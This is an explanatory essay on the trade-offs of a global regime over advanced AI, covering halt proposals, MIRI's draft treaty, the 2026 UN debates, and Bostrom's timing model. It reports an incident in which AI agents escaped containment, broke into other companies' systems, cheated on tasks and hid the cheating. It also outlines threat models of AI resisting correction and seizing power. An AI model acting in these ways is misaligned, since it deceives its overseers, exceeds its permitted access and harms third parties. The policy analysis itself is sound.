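# The costs of a global regime over advanced AI: foregone benefits and the risk of a lasting dystopia

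## What a global regime over advanced AI would do and what it might cost

A global AI regime is an arrangement among states, with monitoring and enforcement, that limits who may develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and how far. Supporters think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. Critics object that the world would lose or postpone any benefits the restricted systems might have brought, and that the powers officials would need for enforcement might lead to an oppressive order that nobody could end.

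### Superintelligence and its dangers

Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, military planning, persuasion and the design of further AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) thought AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. They noted that the leading companies are openly trying to build systems that exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and that many experts expected them to succeed within a few years.

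Recursive self-improvement is another reason to expect rapid progress. If AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and each successor does that research better, progress can accelerate without more human researchers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. Other major developers backed him, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

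A company's warning about the power of its own product deserves some suspicion. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio acknowledged that month that many people suspect a marketing stunt (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He answered that independent experts had validated the dangerous behaviour of current systems. That is a good answer about current systems, but it does not establish when superintelligence will come.

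Advocates of a regime most often cite the danger of loss of control. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term for a situation where humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, named three conditions for it: a goal that the makers did not intend, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three came together in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. By Bengio's account, the agents left their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and altered their answers to hide the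 cheating.

People stopped that incident, but they might be unable to stop a far more capable system with a similar disposition. Barnett and Scher think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and probably to extinction. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable either. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the Hugging Face break-in was mainly a failure of corporate oversight rather than misalignment, and that liability law already offers a tested remedy. If they are right, the case for a new global regime is weaker, because ordinary courts could handle much of the problem.

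An AI with no harmful goals of its own can still be misused by people who want to hurt others. The usual example is a group that gets an AI's help with a biological weapon, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists engineered pandemics first among the risks. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the two major risks are misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

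Barnett and Scher also list war between great powers and a lasting authoritarian order among the risks of advanced AI, and Bengio adds the concentration of power. So fear of tyranny leads some people to want a global regime and others to oppose one.

### Four kinds of regime

Proposals differ in what they would forbid and for how long.

A halt would stop AI systems from becoming more generally capable but still allow existing and narrow systems. Barnett and Scher want a worldwide moratorium that lasts until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophe. Their institute has also drafted an international agreement for this purpose.

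Licensing under common standards would let developers continue only if they satisfied an examiner. Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI (the most capable current systems) much as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. Under his proposal, a developer would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.

A single international project would move the most advanced AI work into one laboratory run jointly by states and bar everyone else from doing it. The closest proposal in the diplomacy of 2026 was French President Emmanuel Macron's call for countries to pool money and computing power to build a frontier open-source model, which Jung (2026) described in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. Macron wanted independence from the great powers, and his plan would let other developers continue their work.

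A short agreed pause would suspend some activity for weeks or months while people check whether it is safe to continue. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. This rule for companies would become a global regime only if states adopted it together.

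These kinds of regime overlap. Bengio says that the companies offer no convincing technical solutions to the risks they admit. If he is right, a licensing board that required proof of safety would have to refuse every application for a frontier system, which would amount to a halt for as long as the proof was missing. A pause that governments keep renewing also amounts to a halt. Some campaigners want a mixture from the start. For example, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants licensing for AI systems in general and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for controls on AI.

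All four would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Much of the discussion is about computing power, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. A compute threshold limits the number of calculations (measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations) that a developer may use to train a model. Barnett and Scher warn that training might not always depend on so many chips. Inspectors would then have to look for something much smaller than a large data centre.

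### What a regime might cost

A regime's opportunity cost is the value of what people give up by choosing it, which here means the benefits of AI that it would delay or prevent. Suppose that unrestricted AI would lead to a cure for some disease in 2035 and that a halt would delay the cure until 2055. The opportunity cost then includes the lives of everyone who dies of the disease in those twenty years. These losses occur even if the regime works perfectly and nobody abuses it. But their size depends on what would have happened without the regime. If unrestricted AI would have killed everyone in 2034, there would have been no cure in 2035 for the halt to delay.

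Delay can also become permanent relinquishment, in which a halt meant to be temporary never ends and the benefits of advanced AI are lost for good. Even a free and comfortable world could keep a ban out of habit, or because no politician wants to be the one who lifts it. Barnett and Scher think the research needed to end their proposed halt safely could take decades, which is long enough for a ban to become a habit.

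Lock-in is a broader term for a state of affairs, good or bad, that has become practically impossible to reverse. A lasting ban on slavery would be a good lock-in. The worst kind is a stable dystopia, a very bad social order that covers the world and that nobody can end. Most discussion concerns one form of it, stable totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, describes this as a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever, and regards complete, enforced subservience to the state as the distinguishing feature of totalitarian rule. Past totalitarian regimes fell to foreign enemies, resistance at home or change after the dictator's death, but a global regime would have no foreign enemies.

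Suppose that all states agree on a compute threshold and set up an inspectorate to enforce it, but the inspectors may visit only the data centres that governments declare, and must give a month's notice. One government builds an undeclared centre inside a mountain and trains a dangerous model there. The model causes a catastrophe, even though the world gave up years of benefits from AI to prevent one.

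In another version, the inspectors can enter any building, read any message and seize any chip. Their mandate has no end date, and only the inspectorate's own council can certify that the danger is over. Thirty years later, scientists learn how to build superintelligence safely, but the council members, who owe their positions to the emergency, decline to certify. If that is all they do, the outcome is permanent relinquishment. If one faction on the council then turns the inspectors against its political opponents, and no country remains outside the system to shelter those opponents, the outcome may be a stable dystopia.

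Stronger powers make the secret data centre less likely but the captured council more dangerous. The two dangers do not always trade off against each other, though. A regime could fail in both ways if its inspectorate terrorised ordinary citizens but still could not get inside a nuclear power's military laboratory. Some features might also reduce one danger without adding much to the other. For example, an agreement could include a relaxation condition, a clause that loosens its limits once a stated requirement is met, without weakening inspection in the meantime.

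80,000 Hours grants that guarding against catastrophic risks may require institutions with strong enforcement powers, but warns that totalitarian actors could capture them, and is unsure how to weigh these risks against each other. Barnett and Scher, who propose a halt, count "slow AI benefits" among its drawbacks. They judge the risk of a bad lock-in under a halt to be medium, the same as under today's light regulation and lower than if the United States raced to control AI alone.

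### The United Nations in September 2026

Governments publicly discussed the question around the opening of the UN General Assembly. On 16 September, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said that anyone who wants development to slow when the risks grow too great needs "more than good intentions".

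The Scientific Panel published its study of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September. The General Assembly had established the Panel in August 2025 and had appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Panel found that stopping this incident did not ensure that more capable agents could be controlled, and wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The Panel endorsed no particular regime because its mandate keeps it from prescribing policy.

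On the same day, national leaders led by Finland and Norway issued a joint statement, which the Finnish president's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Aguirre and others describe it as a declaration by 22 countries. The Finnish copy carries 22 names but represents 20 countries, because two of the signatories are Finnish and one is the President of the European Commission. The text stayed open for more signatures, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The Finnish list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

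The Call's signatories declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This proposal comes closest to licensing under common standards, but it is milder than what Bengio wants, because the institution would only convene states in cases where his examiners would refuse a licence. The Call sets no ceiling on capability and creates no obligations.

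Guterres used his last address to the Assembly, on 22 September, to ask for what Aguirre quotes as the "responsible pacing" of AI, and for a multilateral framework to manage its risks. He compared the situation with the Cold War, when rival powers accepted that they had to manage a shared existential danger. US President Donald Trump spoke later that day and rejected the whole idea. The United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, he said in the account of Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), and he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. This is the objection from opportunity cost in its political form. (Trump also wanted to rename AI "super intelligence", a usage that has nothing to do with the definition given earlier.)

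On 23 September the Security Council heard from Bengio and three company heads: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, and asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify commitments. As an example of AI's benefits, he cited a molecular discovery by Anthropic that might be useful in gene therapy. Delangue thought the greatest risk was an imbalance of AI power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned against fear-based narratives and wanted more open-source AI. According to Xinhua, none of the three company heads asked the Council for a general halt.

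The governments at the meeting disagreed more. Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that France wanted states to write common rules within the UN and that China called for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to set its own controls.

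Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, welcomed the Call on 28 September and asked for binding oversight as the next step, along with investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. In early December the heads of the large American companies were still appealing for limits. AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that established firms shape to their own advantage.

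### Four positions

Four positions recur in the debate over what a global regime would sacrifice. Some people think a global halt is justified because extinction would destroy everything the halt puts at risk and more. Others reply that during the delay, people alive now will die of conditions that advanced AI might have cured. A third view is that an authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere could become a tyranny that nobody can remove, which might be as bad as extinction or worse. People in the middle want limited, temporary or divided controls, which they hope would prevent the worst uses of AI without creating an authority that can never be dismantled.

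## The case for a global halt despite its costs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made the best-known case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write in a supplement to the book, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. But they expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone.

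Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) turned this position into a legal text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement for the United States and China to lead. Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the *Persuasion* essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building something that could overpower every government's security forces.

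### Why the halt would have to be worldwide

The argument starts from the fact that developers train an AI's behaviour rather than write it line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can yet read the finished weights well enough to say what the system is aiming at. According to Miotti, Amodei has said that people understand maybe three percent of what happens inside AI models.

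Alignment is the task of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. MIRI's *The Problem* compares training with natural selection, which favoured humans only for passing on their genes. Humans evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food that once led them to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. Similarly, an AI trained to please human raters might acquire a different goal that happened to coincide with pleasing them during training.

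The wrong goal would do little harm in a weak system, but a system that can carry out long, complicated projects has to get round obstacles. People can be obstacles, because switching the system off or giving it a new goal would prevent it from achieving the old one. Computers, money and influence are also useful for almost any goal. MIRI therefore expects a misaligned superintelligence to resist correction and gather power, whatever its ultimate goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which takes an opponent's pieces because this helps it win, not out of hatred. The AI might kill humans to remove them as rivals, or its factories might make the Earth uninhabitable.

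Engineers usually make dangerous machines safe by watching them fail and fixing them. MIRI thinks this would not work for superintelligence. An AI too weak to take over may behave well only because it has no alternative. The first real test of a stronger AI would come when it could already take over, and if it failed, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the other dangers they list, such as cyberattacks, engineered diseases and police states built on mass surveillance. Because extinction is irreversible, they would accept a halt even if extinction were much less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares assume. They call even a 10% chance unacceptable. They point out that governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

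A 10% risk does not justify a halt by itself, though, because the benefit depends on how much of the risk the halt would remove. Suppose half of it remained, because of secret projects or because the world eventually resumed development no wiser than before. The halt would then reduce the risk by five percentage points, which could still be worth a great deal, since five percent of eight billion people is 400 million.

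Unlike a nuclear weapon, an uncontrollable superintelligence would benefit nobody, and in MIRI's view the country that won the race to build it would die along with the losers. This is why MIRI's researchers think rival states could agree to stop, and why they want a halt to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* likewise objects that a ban on new data centres in the United States would leave Chinese companies free to continue.

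This case for a halt depends on the claim that nobody could control the first superintelligence. If its builder could control it, the race would have a winner, and a state that kept to the halt might be at the mercy of one that cheated. Leaders who think control is likely therefore have a reason to race, even if they take the danger seriously.

The proposed length of the halt depends on how difficult alignment is, which nobody can measure. MIRI could easily see the work taking several generations of researchers. Scher and colleagues grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades in case alignment proves hard. Their argument supports having the ability to halt for decades, but it does not show that a halt that long will be necessary.

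### The draft agreement

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus and could admit other members. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect facilities and propose rule changes. The body's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

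This is a large change from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanied the book. That draft gave every member state a vote in a general conference and set up a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The newer draft relies more on the United States and China and their intelligence services. Those two governments may find it easier to accept, but every other country would be bound by rules it could not vote on.

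Members would ban the training of new models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, monitor smaller runs, keep large groups of AI chips in inspected facilities, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier. The draft would allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

Countries outside the agreement could own or run AI hardware that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans as ways to stop a violator. If these failed, members could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. They would have to explain the attack publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work had ended. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. The draft also presumes that anyone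 who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Members would therefore not have to prove a developer's intentions, but an ordinary company with an oversized training run would be presumed to have the same aim as a rogue state.

Under the draft agreement, a country could leave after twelve months' notice. During that year, the other members could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Members would review the agreement every three years, and it would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous.

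Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a global halt does not exist. MIRI therefore suggests that the United States and China begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They could then set up communication channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs and test verification methods together before negotiating binding limits. Under Miotti's looser proposal, countries would first ban superintelligence at home and then use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter others.

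Some politicians have moved toward a halt. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills in the United States and Britain. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

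Yudkowsky and Soares expect reluctant states to join once they understand the threat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they give the example of North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them on its enemies. The comparison does not help them much, because with superintelligence the fatal act would be building it, and North Korea did build its weapons. Miotti similarly points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired the bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and say that their own agreement could not tolerate even one such failure.

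### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the United States' technological lead. They add that verification might leak sensitive information and that AI companies and financial markets would lose money. The plan would also create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", because officials would control central AI facilities and keep track of researchers, but Scher and colleagues think the present course carries more of that risk. Yudkowsky and Soares are less worried, and argue in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* that banning one more technology would make little difference to the power of states.

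The authors put no figures on these losses. The world would lose more capabilities than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because the limits would apply well before anyone built one. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computation they would allow for a new model. The world could keep such models but not train better ones on the same scale. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the American bill, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

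The restrictions on research are another cost. Scher and colleagues call limiting research "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it, but they see no other way to make a halt last. Even with a cap on computing power, AI would keep getting more capable if developers could still improve their algorithms.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people would die waiting for cures if a safe superintelligence were delayed, but reply that an unsafe one would kill those same people. They would rather speed up ordinary medical research, with help from narrow AI, and offer brain preservation to the dying in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Nobody has ever revived a person from a preserved brain, so preservation offers only a speculative chance. Their main reply is strong if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but much weaker if the risk is 10%. A terminally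 ill person who has a 90% chance of surviving superintelligence, and perhaps of being cured by it, could reasonably want to go ahead.

### Waiting, building defences, or letting AI solve alignment

A halt would be hard to justify if a policy with fewer drawbacks would work as well. One alternative is to let development continue and stop when the danger becomes clear. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* that nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie. Human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains but about four times as large, and an observer who looked only at the brains could not have predicted what size would make moon landings possible. AI inside one company's laboratory might become able to automate all AI research without any visible warning.

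Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes a halt harder. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Better algorithms also reduce the computation that training requires, which makes it easier to hide. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a developer would need about 1/240 of the computation that the same capability requires today.

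This is a good argument against waiting for proof of danger. It also makes the proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP somewhat arbitrary, since no one knows where the threshold is. The world might halt many years too early. Advocates can reply that losing years of benefits by stopping too early is better than losing everything by stopping too late.

A better version of waiting would have governments build the means to stop AI development now and decide later when to use them. MIRI itself calls such an "off switch" the top immediate priority, though it wants governments to use it soon. Someone reliable would have to judge when the time had come, and companies may not be suitable. Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, report that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out that one of its systems had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest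 danger rating in its own rules. The *Financial Times* then reported that the company had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. A public inspectorate might do better, but no such body exists yet.

A second alternative is to build defences, as people have done against most dangerous technologies. Governments could stockpile vaccines and use AI to repair weaknesses in computer networks. Scher and colleagues welcome this work but think it would not be enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence wins in the long run, attackers may have a period when they can use AI to break into systems that nobody has yet repaired. Scher and colleagues also think it overwhelmingly likely that advanced AI would lead to at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against.

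That last claim is a prediction with little evidence, and it does not establish that humanity would die out. They say themselves that humanity would probably survive human misuse of AI. So their answer works best when the attacker is a superintelligence. Defenders would then need an AI of similar ability, and they could trust it only if somebody had already solved alignment.

The third alternative is to have AI do the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team for this in 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, while Anthropic still pursues the approach. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now. But they argue that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that systems that are good enough may be too dangerous to trust. MIRI adds that too few people could recognise a correct solution among many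 plausible wrong ones.

The dilemma assumes that no AI is both capable enough to help and weak enough to control. That may be false, and recent progress makes the question more pressing. Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old mathematical problem, in November 2026. An AI that can contribute to such a proof might well contribute to alignment research. However, mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and nobody has a comparable way to check that a superintelligence would remain safe after it gained the power to act freely. Scher and colleagues are right that relying on AI-assisted alignment research alone would be a gamble. But their halt would deprive alignment researchers of more capable models to study and use, which might prolong the halt.

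### How likely is catastrophe?

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. The estimates that they and MIRI collect vary widely, partly because people were answering different questions.

| Who | Estimate | What the estimate is about |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | More than 90% | Human extinction, unless governments respond aggressively in the near term |
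| Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI (2023) | 10% to 90% | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI methods | 10% | AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years |
| Hinton, in April 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat", with no date |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | 10% to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |

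Amodei's wording covers disasters that a civilisation could recover from, so his figure is not an estimate of extinction. Leike's range is so wide that it mainly reflects uncertainty, and Hinton's two figures differ by a factor of five. Nobody, including these people, could have a record of successful predictions about extinction.

Surveys reach less prominent people. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The median answer was 5%, and most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. So the typical researcher was about half as worried as Scher and colleagues suggest, and far less worried than MIRI. Even so, 5% is an alarming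 answer from people who work on the technology.

The 2026 Hugging Face attack provides more direct evidence. Over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They moved around the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

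This incident supports part of MIRI's argument. OpenAI had not intended the agents to break into another company, and the break-in shows how poorly a leading developer could contain its own systems. But by Bengio's account, the agents had the narrow goal of cheating on their assigned tasks. The incident does not show that a more capable system would try to take permanent control of the world.

Some people who run AI companies also worry about losing control of AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as Faisal reported. That is a reason to constrain the process, but doing so might take much less than a halt. The suspicion that such warnings are marketing does not apply to MIRI, which sells no AI and wants to stop the companies that would profit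 from the hype.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks the fear is confused. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination". They argued that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals that competed for survival and mates, and that AI, which did not evolve that way, has no such instinct unless people build one in.

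MIRI's argument requires a system that pursues some goal persistently and can work out that power would help, but it does not require a survival instinct. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no evolved instincts, and they still broke into other people's computers because it was useful. LeCun's point that machines lack such instincts is a good reply to anyone who simply assumes that a clever machine would want power. He may yet be right about takeover, but the lack of an instinct is not enough to rule it out.

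Other critics attack the quality of the evidence. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, called the extinction thesis "an extraordinary claim" that requires extraordinary evidence, and wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a chain of thought experiments instead. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called their central thesis unproven because it depends on several open questions.

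An argument with many steps deserves less confidence than any one of its steps. Suppose that catastrophe requires four things: that companies build superintelligence soon, that it pursues long-term goals, that those goals are wrong, and that it can defeat humanity. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 41%, less than half of MIRI's figure. To bring the result below 10%, however, a critic would have to put the probability of each step at about 56% or less, or show that one of them is very unlikely. Critics have given good reasons to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, but it is harder to show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

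Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument for them to answer. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who works at MIRI.) They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and have an interest in the matter because critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world. But their charge of unfalsifiability has some force. MIRI can treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment and its good behaviour as a sign that it is biding its time. Other parts of MIRI's theory are easier to test. MIRI predicted that AI systems would pursue their objectives more tenaciously as they got better at long tasks. That could have turned out to be false, but the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026 fits the prediction.

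## The case that delay costs too many lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that everyone now alive would still die if life went on as before, which is what advocates of a halt usually compare superintelligence with. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He thinks that a superintelligence aligned with human interests could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If he is right, every year of delay means the deaths of people whom superintelligence might have saved.

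Bostrom is an unexpected person to make this argument, because he spent much of his career warning about existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. The working paper shocked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who criticised it in *Full speed ahead!*. Bostrom still thinks AI might well cause extinction, as Häggström noted, but argues that the gamble may be worth taking.

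### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He rejects some writers' comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe. The patient might die on the operating table. Without the operation, the chance of dying on any particular day is small, but the patient will probably be dead within months. A sensible patient might accept a dangerous operation, or might wait a little if a better surgeon were about to become available.

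In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only effects on people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, which makes extinction look much worse because it would prevent all those lives. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later, and told readers of the online forum LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, that he might never get to it.

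He also says that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and trying to delay it could backfire. For example, a pause might push the work into secret military projects, or leave behind a control apparatus that moves the world toward totalitarianism.

### Now or never

Bostrom begins by comparing launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without it, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. He assumes that with it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

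Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This figure depends on the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom conceded on LessWrong that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

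Even 33% is above most estimates of the chance of catastrophe from well-known researchers, though far below MIRI's. If the only alternative were never building superintelligence, people who cared only about their own lifespans and expected to share in the benefits would have good reason to take the gamble. But MIRI wants to wait until the launch is safer rather than forgo superintelligence forever, so the more important calculation is how long a wait would be worthwhile.

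### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model uses these quantities:

- *t* is the number of years until the launch.
- *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, which gives people an average of 40 more years.
- *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
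- *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). A fall of 10% a year gives an *r* of about 0.105.

After *t* years, the risk has fallen to *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The average person can then expect to live this many more years:

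*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the time that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest where the slope of this curve is zero, and setting the slope to zero gives

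*p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) = *m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>.

Solving for *t* gives the best launch date:

*t*<sup>∗</sup> = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304/0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. With an initial risk of 50%, the same steps give 9.4 years. Both results match Bostrom's table.

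The equation also gives the risk people would accept at launch. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance that it would kill everyone has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*), or 18.6%, however high it was at the start. After that, an average person gains less from another year of safety research than they lose by risking death before the launch.

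The waits are longest when safety research progresses slowly but still fast enough to be worth waiting for, and shorter when it goes much faster or slower. If the risk fell by 90% a year, a world that started at 50% risk would need to wait only 1.7 years. If the risk never fell, waiting would achieve nothing, and the best choice would be to launch at once, even at a risk of 95%.

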